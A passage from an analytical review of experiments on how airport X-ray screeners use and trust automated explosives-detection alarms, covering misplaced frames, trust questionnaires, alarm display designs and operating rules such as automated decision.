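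Each screener judged 534 two-view images, of which 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. For all three groups of screeners, the machine drew frames on 48 of the bomb images and on 32 images that contained no explosive. The groups differed only in what those 32 images contained.

| Group | Wrong frames on harmless images | Wrong frames on images with a gun | Wrong frames on images with a knife |
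|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 |

The machine had a hit rate of 75%, a false alarm rate of 7%, and a PPV of 0.6 (48 of 80 alarms). The experimenters explained beforehand that an image with a frame might contain a gun or knife outside the frame, and everyone practised on 66 images with feedback.

Even so, the hit rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower in both groups with miscues than in the group with only ordinary false alarms. This difference probably understates the harm of a single miscue, because the hit rate covers all 32 images with a knife and at most 16 of them had a miscue. If the whole difference came from those 16 images, the hit rate on them was about 16 percentage points lower. In the mixed group, where only eight knife images had a miscue, the drop would be about twice as large.

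That second figure seems unlikely to be the direct effect of a frame. Huegli and colleagues suggest that the mixed group did worse because the machine's errors were inconsistent. In the group with only miscues, screeners could learn to keep searching because a wrong frame always meant there was a gun or knife elsewhere, whereas in the mixed group it meant this only half the time. Chance differences between groups of about 33 people could also have contributed, since the statistical evidence for the knife result is modest.

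The results for guns only partly fit the explanation that the frame distracts screeners. Screeners in the mixed group found fewer guns than those who saw only false alarms, but those who saw only miscues did not. If distraction were the whole cause, the miscue-only group should have done worse, because it saw twice as many miscues as the mixed group. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* (2025) attributes the smaller effect on guns to their larger size and more consistent shapes.

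These losses are much smaller than in the student experiment by Goh and colleagues, in which participants missed most of the knives when the aid marked something else. Huegli and colleagues point out that the students saw greyscale images, whereas colour makes prohibited items easier to find. Goh's aid also searched for knives, so a student could reasonably rely on its mark alone, whereas an EDSCB searches for explosives and the screener knows that they must find any knives themselves. Finally, the students' result covers only the miscues, while the 8 points are an average that includes images without a frame.

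The reason the frames harmed the search is uncertain. Screeners may stop searching after they have dealt with the framed object. Researchers have similarly found that when a search has more than one target, finding one makes people more likely to miss another, especially if it looks different. Response times did not differ between the groups, but this does not rule out an early stop, because a screener could spend an extra second on the framed object and a second less on the rest of the bag. Huegli and colleagues note that eye tracking could distinguish the explanations.

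Miscues did not affect bomb detection, which was between 90% and 93% in all three groups. Since the machine marked only 75% of the bombs, screeners must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. In the 2022 experiment, with bombs inside electronic devices, screeners found at most 40% of the unmarked bombs.

The number of false frames on harmless images did not measurably affect how many harmless images screeners reported. The false alarm rate of a group that saw 32 of these frames did not differ significantly from that of a group that saw none. Screeners were evidently good at clearing false alarms when they knew what a bomb should look like.

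### The argument about complacency

Huegli and colleagues think their data are evidence against complacency. In the 2022 study, screeners recognised most false alarms and cleared more of the unmarked harmless images than of the unmarked bombs. In the 2025 study, screeners again accepted far more true alarms than false ones, and they accepted fewer wrong alarms when all the wrong alarms were miscues. The researchers conclude that screeners actively process alarms and adapt to the machine's errors. They add that nobody can become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

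There is good evidence against one kind of complacency, in which screeners accept whatever the machine marks. The evidence is weaker against the kind that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, in which people monitor automation poorly. A screener can reject false alarms and still neglect the parts of the image that the machine has not framed, and the missed knives are consistent with such neglect.

The lower compliance with miscues has another possible explanation. In 2025, the researchers counted screeners as complying only if they reported a target and marked the framed object. A screener who noticed the knife would mark it instead, which counted as not complying but requires no learning about the machine. On an ordinary false alarm, there is no real target to mark, so a screener who suspects something is more likely to choose the framed object.

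The stronger evidence against complacency is that screeners found at least 60% of the bombs the machine did not frame, so they cannot have left the search for explosives entirely to it. But the machine missed one bomb in four, and 12% of the test images contained a bomb, so screeners got regular practice at finding its misses, with 16 chances each in little more than an hour. At a checkpoint where 1.5% of bags contain a simulated explosive, a screener using the same machine would have to check over 4,000 bags to get as many chances.

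### Why the results differ

The table compares the four papers. All the screeners resolved alarms on screen, except those who worked without a machine or under automated decision in 2018.

| Experiment | Screeners and images | Machine hit rate | Machine false alarm rate | PPV | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hättenschwiler and colleagues, 2018 | New and experienced staff at two airports; one view | – | – | – | Automated decision led to better detection than on-screen resolution |
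| Hügli and colleagues, 2020 | 122; two views | 86%, 60%, 21% | 20%, 5%, 5% | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | Compliance was 28%, 48% and 32%; with the first machine, screeners ignored about half of true alarms on bare explosives |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2022 | 98; two views | 75% | 9% | 0.26 | Screeners ignored 42% of true alarms with electronics in trays and 54% with electronics in bags |
| Huegli and colleagues, 2025 | 99; two views | 75% | 7% | 0.6 | Miscues reduced knife detection by about 8 points; bomb detection was 90–93% |

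The machines in the 2022 and 2025 experiments had the same hit rate and similar false alarm rates, but the joint hit rate for bombs was 39–54% in 2022 and 90–93% in 2025. The higher PPV in 2025 gave screeners a better reason to accept alarms, but it cannot easily explain why they also found many more of the bombs that triggered no alarm. The difficulty of the targets explains why screeners did better both with and without an alarm. In 2022, an electronic device hid the components that screeners learn to look for, which made a bomb almost as hard to recognise as bare explosive.

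Experience may also have contributed. The 2022 screeners averaged 28 years old, and nearly half had worked for less than a year. Those tested in 2025 were about 12 years older on average, though age is only a rough sign of experience. The 2018 results suggest that new screeners find fewer bombs without help.

The 2020 experiment gives the clearest evidence on difficulty because it avoids these differences between airports. The same screeners, using the same machine, complied more with alarms on bombs than with alarms on bare explosives, and were more confident about bombs. Screeners accept a true alarm when they can check it against something they recognise, but in those cases they lose little without an alarm. They often dismiss alarms they can't check this way, even though the alarm is then the best evidence available.

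The type of image probably matters less for bare explosives, since CASRA reports similar results with one view and with two. But none of the four experiments compared the two types directly, and none used tomography. A three-dimensional image that the screener can rotate might make some targets easier to recognise. Tomography should also reduce false alarms, and therefore miscues.

### From the simulator to the checkpoint

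Targets were far more common in these experiments than at work. Explosives appeared in 4.2% of the images in the 2022 study, about 9% in the 2020 study and 12% in the 2025 study, compared with about 1–2% at a checkpoint that uses artificial threats. At a prevalence of 1.5%, the machine in the 2025 study would have a PPV of about 0.14 instead of 0.6. Screeners would have less reason to believe its alarms, and they would also expect fewer targets. The bomb detection rate of 90–93% is therefore probably higher than an airport could expect from the same machine and staff.

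Huegli and colleagues also expect miscues to do more harm when weapons are rare. This is plausible, because screeners then have less reason to search beyond a harmless framed object.

Explosives are rare at checkpoints, so if screeners there accepted true and false alarms at the same rates as in 2022, only about one in 16 of the bags whose alarms they dismissed would contain an explosive, instead of one in six or seven. Nearly all of those explosives would be tests. Dismissing the alarms would still be a mistake if missing a real bomb is more than about 15 times as bad as searching a harmless bag.

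The 2022 session lasted about an hour and the 2025 session about 90 minutes, including instructions and a break. After practice, screeners saw no more than 34 wrong frames. A machine with a 20% false alarm rate, at five images a minute, would produce that many in about 35 minutes. The experiments can therefore detect a cry-wolf effect that develops quickly, but not alarm fatigue that builds up over weeks or months. They also cannot rule out the opposite, that screeners slowly learn which harmless objects set off their own machine and become better at recognising false alarms.

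In these experiments, a wrong answer did not delay a passenger, give a colleague a bag to search, or let a bomb onto an aircraft. At a checkpoint, a queue might push screeners to clear more alarms, while responsibility for passengers' lives might push them to clear fewer. It is unclear from these experiments which pressure is stronger. The screeners also knew they were in a study, which may have made them more careful than on an ordinary shift.

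The frames were also artificial, since experts in the 2022 and 2025 experiments placed them by hand on objects that seemed realistic. A real EDSCB marks objects whose material resembles explosive, and some of these may look more suspicious than the objects an expert would choose. If so, screeners at a checkpoint would find false alarms harder to clear than screeners in the experiments did, and their acceptance rates for true and false alarms would differ less.

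All four papers come from one research group. Schwaninger is an author of each, and CASRA, which he chairs, provided the images and simulator for the 2025 experiment. The group's main result is that screeners dismiss many true alarms on targets they cannot recognise. It has found this in three separate experiments and has varied the machines and targets. But the experiments share methods, so if hand-placed frames or the choice of images made true alarms unusually easy to dismiss, the same bias could have affected all of them. Another laboratory could test this by recording the alarms of a working EDSCB and showing screeners those images with the machine's own frames.

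## What screeners say about trust and how they act

At the end of the 2022 and 2025 experiments, the screeners filled in a questionnaire about how much they trusted the machine. The questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas measuring how often screeners dismiss true alarms or miss bombs the machine didn't mark takes hundreds of test images. If the answers predicted these errors, an airport could check for automation bias with a short survey.

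### The trust checklist

Most researchers treat trust in a machine as an attitude. A person who trusts a machine expects it to help them reach a goal, even though the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something if it fails. Compliance and reliance are behaviours, and they may not match the screener's trust. A screener may trust a machine and still clear a bag the machine has marked because it looks harmless, or distrust the machine and follow it anyway because the image offers no better evidence.

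The screening experiments measured trust with a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate statements such as "The system is reliable" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (totally agree). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust. In the original data the two sets of ratings were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, so Jian and colleagues treated them as two ends of a single scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the distrust ratings and average all 12 items.

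*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a single score can measure both trust and distrust. The researchers showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car that behaved either well or badly. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, but a statistical model with two separate scales fitted the answers better than a model with one, so they advise against an overall score. The two-scale model still met only some of the usual criteria for a good fit, and people may answer negative statements differently for reasons unrelated to trust.

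The average trust score on the checklist was 4.1 for the car and 4.6 for the chatbot when they behaved well, and about 2 for each when they behaved badly. The checklist seems to capture people's opinion of a machine reasonably well, but these participants only watched, so their ratings could not show whether opinion predicts behaviour.

### Students and screeners with the same aid

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) measured both reported trust and behaviour. The study compared 30 certified screeners, who had at most three years' experience, with 30 students, after excluding a 31st student for poor detection. Participants judged 265 greyscale images, half of which contained a gun or knife, and had up to 20 seconds for each.

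Half of each group worked alone. The other half had an automated aid and could switch at any time between no help, a red frame around the whole bag, and a red frame around the suspicious object. The aid was right on 75% of images. It raised an alarm on every bag with a weapon, but it also raised false alarms and sometimes framed the wrong object when a weapon was present. Participants knew only that it might sometimes fail.

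| Average | Screeners alone | Screeners with aid | Students alone | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Weapons correctly marked | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Self-confidence (1–10) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1–7) | – | 4.27 | – | 3.95 |
| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved the students' detection but made no measurable difference to the screeners'. The difference between the two groups' gains narrowly missed statistical significance for d′ but was clear for marking the weapon in the right place. Even with the aid, students performed far worse than screeners without it. Screeners had little to gain because guns and knives are among the targets they know best. Chavaillaz and colleagues acknowledge that harder items such as explosives might have changed how screeners used the aid.

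Trust did not differ significantly between screeners and students. The test statistic in the paper is more than twice what the published averages imply, but neither value is significant. Yet screeners complied with far more alarms than students did, and also relied more on the aid when it gave no alarm. The researchers had predicted the opposite.

Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that screeners judged the aid's accuracy better than students did and used it to confirm their own decisions, while students used it as a guide. They note that the screeners' compliance of 76% was close to the aid's reliability of 75%.

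But skill alone could explain most of the difference. The averages for people working alone convert to hit rates of roughly 76% for screeners and 48% for students, and false alarm rates of roughly 6% and 11%. If the aid's false alarms and miscues were equally common, 80% of its alarms fell on bags with a weapon. Screeners who ignored the aid would then have "complied" with about 62% of its alarms, and students with about 41%. That gap of 21 percentage points is slightly larger than the observed gap. The same calculation for reliance gives 94% for screeners and 89% for students, close to the observed 96% and 88%. The aid seems to have raised agreement with its alarms by about 15 points in both groups, so there is little reason to think that screeners and students used it differently.

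Chavaillaz and colleagues also checked whether individuals who trusted the aid more followed it more. The correlation between trust and compliance was 0.56 among the 15 students, which was statistically significant, and −0.06 among the 12 screeners in this analysis. Trust did not correlate with reliance in either group. The samples are too small to conclude that trust guides beginners but not professionals. The true correlation between trust and compliance among screeners could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, and the two groups' correlations do not differ significantly.

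The experiment also could not reveal omission errors. The aid never missed a weapon, so participants were always right to rely on it when it flagged nothing.

### Trust ratings in the 2022 and 2025 experiments

In the 2022 study by Huegli and colleagues, the explosives detection system for cabin baggage (EDSCB) did miss bombs, and more screeners answered the questionnaire than in the earlier study. Trust ratings came from 59 screeners who had judged images with the EDSCB. None of the six correlations between trust and behaviour was significant.

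| Images | Correlation of trust with compliance | Correlation of trust with reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| With a bomb | −0.22 | 0.20 |
| Without a bomb | −0.03 | 0.13 |

Screeners who trusted the machine more accepted, if anything, slightly fewer of its alarms, although they should have accepted more if trust drove compliance. The most important figure for automation bias is the 0.20 for reliance on images with a bomb, because it concerns bombs that the machine missed and the screener then cleared. It is positive, as one would expect if trusting screeners were more prone to omission errors, but it is small and could easily be due to chance.

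In 2025, Huegli and colleagues compared groups of screeners whose machines made different errors. Differences in average trust ratings were negligible, with 2.86 in the group with only ordinary false alarms, 3.02 in the group with only miscues, and 3.04 in the group with both. Behaviour did differ. Screeners in both groups with miscues missed more knives, and those who saw only miscues accepted fewer of the wrong alarms.

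Huegli and colleagues think screeners based their trust on how well the machine found bombs. This fits the design, because the machine's hit rate was the same in every group. It could also explain why the ratings were lower than in 2019, when the aid raised an alarm on every weapon. If that aid's two kinds of error were equally common, about 60% of its frames were on a weapon, just as 60% of the 2025 machine's frames were on a bomb. In that case, alarms from the two machines were equally likely to be right, and the clearest difference was that the 2025 machine missed a quarter of the bombs.

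That explanation seems to conflict with a remark by McCarley, one of the researchers who ran the knife experiments with volunteers. According to Flinders University, he said people tend to lose more trust in an aid after a false alarm than after a miss. But people often don't notice misses, whereas the 2025 screeners knew the machine's hit rate and found most of the unmarked bombs themselves. The experiments also used different targets, images and staff, so the lower ratings may have had another cause.

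### Why trust and behaviour differ

Small sample size is a good explanation for the missing correlations among the 2019 screeners, but a weaker one for compliance in 2022. With 59 people, the 2022 data are compatible with a true correlation between trust and overall compliance of up to about 0.15, so a strong positive correlation is unlikely.

The small number of images limits the 2022 experiment's findings on omission errors more than the number of screeners does. Each screener saw only four unmarked bombs, so luck had a large effect on individual scores, which weakens any measured correlation. If only a third of the variation between screeners' scores reflected lasting differences, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.20. The experiment therefore does not rule out a moderate link between trust and over-reliance.

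Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments on many kinds of automation and also found that the average correlation between trust and dependence across people was quite low. Making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it changed behaviour. An airport that installed better software might therefore see screeners' trust ratings rise well before the screeners accepted many more true alarms.

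In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants' trust after 40 trials depended on both the automation's reliability and their general tendency to trust. Two screeners may therefore respond to alarms in the same way but report different levels of trust in the machine.

A single score also doesn't show which of the machine's functions a screener trusts. An EDSCB finds many explosives, raises many false alarms and does not look for knives. A screener who rates the statement "The system is reliable" has to combine these facts, and two screeners who know the machine equally well may combine them differently. Scharowski and colleagues' separate scores for trust and distrust would help a little, since a screener could score high on both, but each score would still cover the whole machine.

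Evidence from outside screening supports more specific measures, because trust can be related to over-reliance on one part of a task but not on the task as a whole. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), people who trusted an AI more were more likely to follow it when it wrongly identified the source of carbohydrate in a meal, but trust did not correlate with following it on the overall decision.

Self-confidence may matter as much as trust. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, ran three experiments in which people managed a warehouse or identified hostile ships and could decide whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. There was a hint of the same pattern in the 2019 screening experiment, where three of the 15 screeners with an aid chose to work without its help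 throughout, while none of the far less confident students did.

However, choosing to switch an aid on is different from accepting its alarm. In the 2020 experiment, screeners complied more with alarms on bombs, the targets they were more confident about. They would have complied less if confidence simply made people ignore the aid. Confidence probably affects whether screeners want help, and their ability to recognise the target then affects whether they accept a true alarm. Huegli and colleagues collected a confidence rating for every image for their 2022 and 2025 papers but did not analyse these ratings in either, so they may already have the data for a better test.

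The 2022 paper attributes its result to screeners being unable to judge the machine's errors on difficult images and falling back on rules of thumb, such as matching their answers to the odds. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, and a screener's choice of rule might depend on trust.

### Whether a survey could warn an airport

A general trust score would be a poor predictor of automation bias. If the correlation of 0.20 between trust and clearing unmarked bombs is real, a screener from the more trusting half of the staff would have about a 56% chance of being in the half that clears more of those bombs, compared with 50% for someone picked at random.

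A team's low average trust rating could also mislead a manager into thinking that nobody is complacent. The 2025 screeners rated their trust in the machine at about 3 out of 7, but miscues still led them to miss knives. Similarly, mistrusting the software did not protect every mammogram reader in the case study that Alberdi and colleagues drew on.

There also appear to be no published interviews or surveys of screeners who work with EDSCB or APIDS every day. The screeners whose trust ratings are described here gave them after about an hour with a simulated machine. Months of false alarms, each followed by a bag search and an annoyed passenger, might produce stronger opinions that are more closely tied to behaviour.

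Measuring behaviour directly is more promising. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a method based on signal detection theory, which compares a person's thresholds for reporting a target when there is an alarm and when there is none. A larger difference between the thresholds means the person gives the machine more weight.

The false alarm rates from 2022 allow a rough version of this comparison. Screeners who judged trays reported 13% of harmless images with a frame and 9% of those without, so their thresholds for reporting the two kinds of image were about 0.2 standard deviations apart. Screeners who judged bags reported 8% and 3%, which puts their thresholds about 0.5 standard deviations apart. With that machine, the odds of a bomb were about 30 times as high after an alarm as after no alarm, and an ideal screener's thresholds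 would have been nearly 3 standard deviations apart. The calculation assumes that the machine's errors were independent of the screener's and that framed harmless items looked no more suspicious than the rest. Even so, it suggests that the screeners' main problem was giving the machine too little weight, the opposite of automation bias.

Many airports already use threat image projection, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues note, so they have some of the means to do this. If projected threats appeared both with and without alarm frames, an airport could count dismissed alarms and omission errors separately, although it would need many images per screener. A short simulator test would be quicker. *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions* (2023) found that people's early compliance predicted their later compliance, though the paper calls for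 a more robust study.

A survey could still reveal misunderstandings if it asked specific questions instead of using general statements about trust. An airport might ask screeners how many alarms in 100 they think are true, and which prohibited items the machine is not designed to detect. A screener who believes that an EDSCB also detects knives needs to be corrected regardless of their trust score.

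## Trials of interface designs and operating rules

Screeners in the 2022 experiment gave the machine's alarms too little weight, and in 2025 misplaced frames made screeners miss knives. Designers can try to reduce these errors by changing what an alarm looks like, how much it tells the screener, or when it appears. Without changing the display, an airport can also change who decides what happens to a bag that sets off an alarm. Researchers have tested the display changes mainly on students and other volunteers.

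### Telling the screener where to look

An aid can classify the whole image (an indirect cue) or mark the suspicious object (a direct cue). A direct cue replaces much of the search, so it should reduce failures to look at a target. In *Automation in visual inspection tasks*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2018) compared the two formats with 140 participants who looked for prohibited items in X-ray images of cabin bags. Twenty worked without an aid, and the others had indirect cues, direct cues, or an adaptable aid that let them choose either type or no cues. Direct cues clearly led to the best detection and the fastest responses.

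The adaptable aid brought no benefit. Participants could ask for more help when they needed it, but they used the choice only to select the level they preferred. A screener who dislikes frames could therefore switch them off and lose their help on the most difficult bags.

An average advantage for direct cues can hide serious losses on images where the cue is wrong. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) measured these losses separately. Participants checked images of chocolate moulds, each holding 81 bars, for a single faulty bar. A simulated AI system first indicated whether the mould was faulty, and in half of the experiment it also drew a red box around the supposed fault. Müller and colleagues call the box an explanation because it shows which part of the image led to the system's decision, but it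 serves the same purpose as the frame on a screener's monitor.

In the second experiment, 30 participants had up to five seconds per image to find the most difficult type of fault. Their error rates were as follows.

| What the system did | Errors with the verdict alone | Errors with the verdict and box |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, with any box in the right place | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, with any box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
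| Missed the fault | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Raised a false alarm | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Correctly cleared the mould | 2.8% | 2.2% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Correct boxes far outnumbered misplaced ones, so the overall error rate still fell from 24% to about 13%. A correct box prevented about 31 errors per 100 faulty moulds, while a misplaced box caused about 25. Boxes would therefore reduce misses on the moulds they mark if more than about 45% of the boxes were correct.

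When the box was in the wrong place, the verdict was still right, because the mould did contain a fault. Participants often checked the marked bar, found it intact, and cleared the mould, so the misplaced box led them to reject correct advice.

Eye tracking showed that participants cut their search short when the box was misplaced. They looked at the real fault on 54% of moulds, compared with 75% when they had only the verdict, and searched outside the box for 1.6 seconds instead of 2.6. Their total response time hardly changed, apparently because they used the time saved to check the box. The same trade-off could explain why response times did not differ between groups in the 2025 miscue experiment by Huegli and colleagues.

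The first chocolate experiment, which included easier faults, showed the same pattern with smaller benefits and losses. In both experiments, two thirds of the moulds were faulty, and the faults were harder to find than to recognise. Bare explosive is harder to recognise than to find, so a frame should help less.

A less prominent frame might limit the harm, but it would probably also lose some of the benefit. Müller and colleagues cite research on radiological images in which complete circles, compared with broken ones, made people better at detecting tumours inside the circle but worse at detecting them elsewhere.

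### False alarms that look like threats

Some false alarms are easy to dismiss because the framed object looks nothing like a weapon. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested how much this matters by having 120 psychology students each judge 256 greyscale images of bags, half of which contained a gun or knife. The aid's false alarms marked objects shaped somewhat like a weapon for one group and objects with a completely different shape for the other.

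Students were less sensitive to targets when the false alarms were plausible, with a d′ of 2.14 compared with 2.57. They also complied with more of the aid's alarms, 79% compared with 70%. (The paper's abstract states both results the wrong way round.)

Sensitivity was lower almost entirely because students wrongly reported harmless bags. The paper's averages and its measure of response bias imply false alarm rates of about 20% with plausible frames and 7% with implausible ones, and hit rates of about 90% and 87%. At a checkpoint, lookalikes would therefore lead to needless searches more than to missed weapons. Obviously wrong alarms may have reduced the hit rate slightly by making students doubt the true alarms, but trust ratings did not differ between the groups.

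As an algorithm improves, it will presumably first stop marking the objects that least resemble threats, so most of its remaining false alarms will be lookalikes. Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that a more capable system could therefore make screeners perform worse. But the effect also depends on the number of false alarms. If a screener accepts one in ten obvious false alarms and half of the lookalikes, replacing 100 obvious ones with 20 lookalikes leaves the number of needless searches at ten. This problem probably matters more for APIDS, which recognises objects, than for an EDSCB, which responds to material.

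Half of the students also read an explanation of why the aid might fail, which stressed that it could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking target. Contrary to the researchers' hopes, the explanation neither protected trust nor improved performance, and it slowed the students who read it. They took 1.6 seconds instead of 1.4 to report a target and, with the less reliable aid, 4.5 seconds instead of 3.5 on harmless images.

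The explanation did not correct students' estimates of the aid's reliability either. They put the accuracy of an aid that was right 91% of the time at about 71%. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that interactive practice with examples and feedback might work better than a short text.

### Alarms that show how certain the machine is

A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, shows how confident the machine is. It is meant to reduce the cry-wolf effect by letting screeners take strong alarms seriously without giving weak ones the same weight. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested this format in a simulated subway checkpoint. Graduate students judged images of bags using an aid that was right on 70%, 80% or 90% of images. Of the images, 30% contained a forbidden item such as a gun or knife.

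The binary version displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded version also had "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain verdicts. For each message, the frequencies in the paper give the following probability that the image contained a forbidden item.

| Message | Aid right on 70% of images | Aid right on 90% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Binary "Danger" | 50% | 79% |
| Binary "Safe" | 16% | 5% |
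| Graded "Danger" | 69% | 89% |
| Graded "Warning" | 41% | 43% |
| Graded "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% |
| Graded "Safe" | 9% | 2% |

An ideal user would never do worse with graded alarms than with binary ones, because they could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". But with the 90% reliable aid, participants' sensitivity was much lower with graded alarms, at 1.87 compared with about 2.84 for binary ones (F(1,15) = 12.86, p = .003). The aid alone had a sensitivity of 2.56. The published analysis implies that sensitivity was slightly higher with graded alarms at 70% and 80% reliability, by roughly 0.15 at one level and 0.4 at the other, but these differences were not significant and could easily be due to chance.

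Each reliability group had only six people. If one of them had misunderstood the graded messages and scored close to zero, that score alone would have lowered the group's average by about half a point. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed data from 18. Zhou excluded one participant for being less accurate than the aid, but does not explain the other two exclusions.

The drop at 90% reliability is also surprisingly large, because only 16 images in 100 carried either of the uncertain messages. Participants' sensitivity would still have been about 2.1 if they had guessed at random on those 16 and judged the other 84 as well as they did with the binary alarm. Either the graded messages also disrupted decisions about the clearer images, or chance exaggerated the effect.

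Zhou recommends graded alarms for less reliable machines and binary alarms for more reliable ones. The experiment gives no statistically significant support for the first recommendation, and the evidence for the second comes from six people. Graded alarms remain a plausible remedy for ignored alarms, but an airport has little reason yet to choose them over binary ones.

The messages would also be correct at different rates at an airport. At a prevalence of 1.5%, the more reliable aid's graded "Danger" would be right about 22% of the time and its "Warning" about 3%, compared with 12% for the binary alarm. A screener who learned that "Warning" was nearly always wrong might ignore it altogether. Grading is meant to make the stronger message more credible, and it would still do so.

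Participants also tried a version that hid every image the aid judged safe. Zhou calls this an automated decision, and airports call it image on alarm only. People with the 70% reliable aid considered it unacceptable, since it would hide 9 of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. Those with the 90% reliable aid gave it the highest average trust ratings, although only the ratings for perceived reliability differed significantly between formats. Zhou left this version out of the sensitivity analysis because hiding images changes the participant's task, so the experiment does not show whether it improved detection.

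### Searching before the alarm appears

Delaying the alarm until screeners have searched the image could keep them from stopping early at a misplaced frame or being too reassured when there is no frame. In Kunar's mammogram experiment, participants who searched before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers without raising more false alarms. Boskemper and colleagues also varied when an aid's output appeared relative to an image of a bag, but people used it inefficiently whatever the timing. The two results are compatible because Boskemper's aid gave its verdict as text, which could not draw the eye to the wrong place.

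A checkpoint could require screeners to record a decision before they see the alarm. This need not add much time. If one image in ten has an alarm and the screener spends five more seconds on each of those, average screening time rises by half a second per image.

The benefit for explosives might be small as well. In the 2022 experiment, screeners found 18% of the bombs that the machine had not framed when electronics were in bags, and 40% when electronics were in trays. Even if over-reliance on the machine caused this whole difference and having screeners decide first removed it, the joint hit rate for bags would rise by only five to six percentage points, because the machine missed only a quarter of the bombs. Screeners would still dismiss many true alarms, and having already cleared the bag might make them more reluctant to change their minds.

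The benefit could be larger for guns and knives, because an EDSCB frame never marks them correctly and can only distract the screener from them. The delay would let the screener look for weapons before a frame appeared. An airport could test this by repeating the 2025 miscue experiment with frames that appear only after the screener's first decision.

### Comparing operating rules on the same images

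A different operating rule could change detection far more than a better frame. The 2022 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, in which working screeners looked for bombs inside electronic devices, supplies the figures for a comparison. The machine had a hit rate h of 0.75. When the electronics were in bags, screeners accepted a share c of 0.46 of the true alarms and cleared a share r of 0.82 of the bombs that had no alarm. The joint hit rate formula, hc + (1 − h)(1 − r), then gives:

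- On-screen alarm resolution: 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.39.
- Image on alarm only: 0.75 × 0.46 = 0.35.
- Automated decision, with the screener still inspecting the other images: 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.80.

The same method gives the share of harmless images that lead to a search. The machine's false alarm rate was 9%, and screeners reported 8% of harmless images with a frame and 3% of those without. Under on-screen resolution, about 3.5% of harmless images therefore lead to a search (0.09 × 0.08 + 0.91 × 0.03). The table also includes results for electronics in trays and for a variant of "image on alarm only" in which every explosives alarm leads to a search, as the 2023 European regulation requires.

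| Operating rule | Bombs caught, electronics in bags | Harmless images sent to search, bags | Bombs caught, electronics in trays | Harmless images sent to search, trays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen alarm resolution | 39% | 3.5% | 54% | 9% |
| Image on alarm only, screener judges every alarm | 35% | 0.7% | 44% | 1.2% |
| Image on alarm only, every explosives alarm searched | 75% | 9% | 75% | 9% |
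| Automated decision, screener inspects the other images | 80% | 12% | 85% | 17% |

These figures were calculated, not measured in a trial. The calculations are based on the assumptions that screeners would behave the same way under every rule and that a search always finds the bomb.

For electronics in bags, automated decision catches about twice as many bombs as on-screen resolution and sends more than three times as many harmless bags to search. At a prevalence of 1.5%, 1,000 bags would contain 15 simulated bombs. Automated decision would catch about 12 of them and on-screen resolution about 6, but automated decision would also send about 81 more harmless bags to search, or 13 for each additional bomb caught.

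The third row of the table is important for new European lanes. The image-on-alarm-only rule looks dangerous in the second row because the screener can clear a bag with an explosives alarm. If every such bag goes to search, the checkpoint catches everything the machine marks, and withholding the other images lowers detection of these bombs by only about five percentage points. An airport that adopts the rule therefore depends heavily on the machine's hit rate. It also depends on APIDS to find the guns and knives in images that no screener sees.

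Sampling error among the screeners could not change the main ranking, which puts automated decision ahead of on-screen resolution. Huegli and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 0.41 to 0.51 for c and 0.76 to 0.89 for r. At the extremes of these intervals, on-screen resolution catches between 34% and 44% of the bombs, and automated decision between 78% and 81%. But the intervals do not account for uncertainty from the choice of images, and only four of the bombs had no frame.

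Changes in screeners' behaviour are a larger source of uncertainty. If screeners saw only images with an alarm, a larger share of their images would contain a bomb, and they might accept more true alarms. An increase from 46% to 52% would be enough for the "image on alarm only" rule to catch as many bombs as on-screen resolution. The small difference between the two rules is therefore not reliable evidence of which would work better.

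A smaller share of alarms would be true at a checkpoint than in the experiment. At a prevalence of 1.5%, about 11% of the 2022 machine's alarms would be true, compared with 26% in the experiment. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) found that screeners complied less with a machine when fewer of its alarms were correct, so screeners at a checkpoint might dismiss more true alarms than in the experiment. This would reduce detection under both rules that let screeners dismiss alarms, but not under automated decision.

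Automated decision could also change how screeners behave. Screeners who know that the machine's alarms always lead to a search might leave explosives to the machine and concentrate on weapons. If they found none of the unmarked bombs, the checkpoint would still catch the 75% that the machine marks. They might also search more carefully, since they would no longer spend time judging the alarms.

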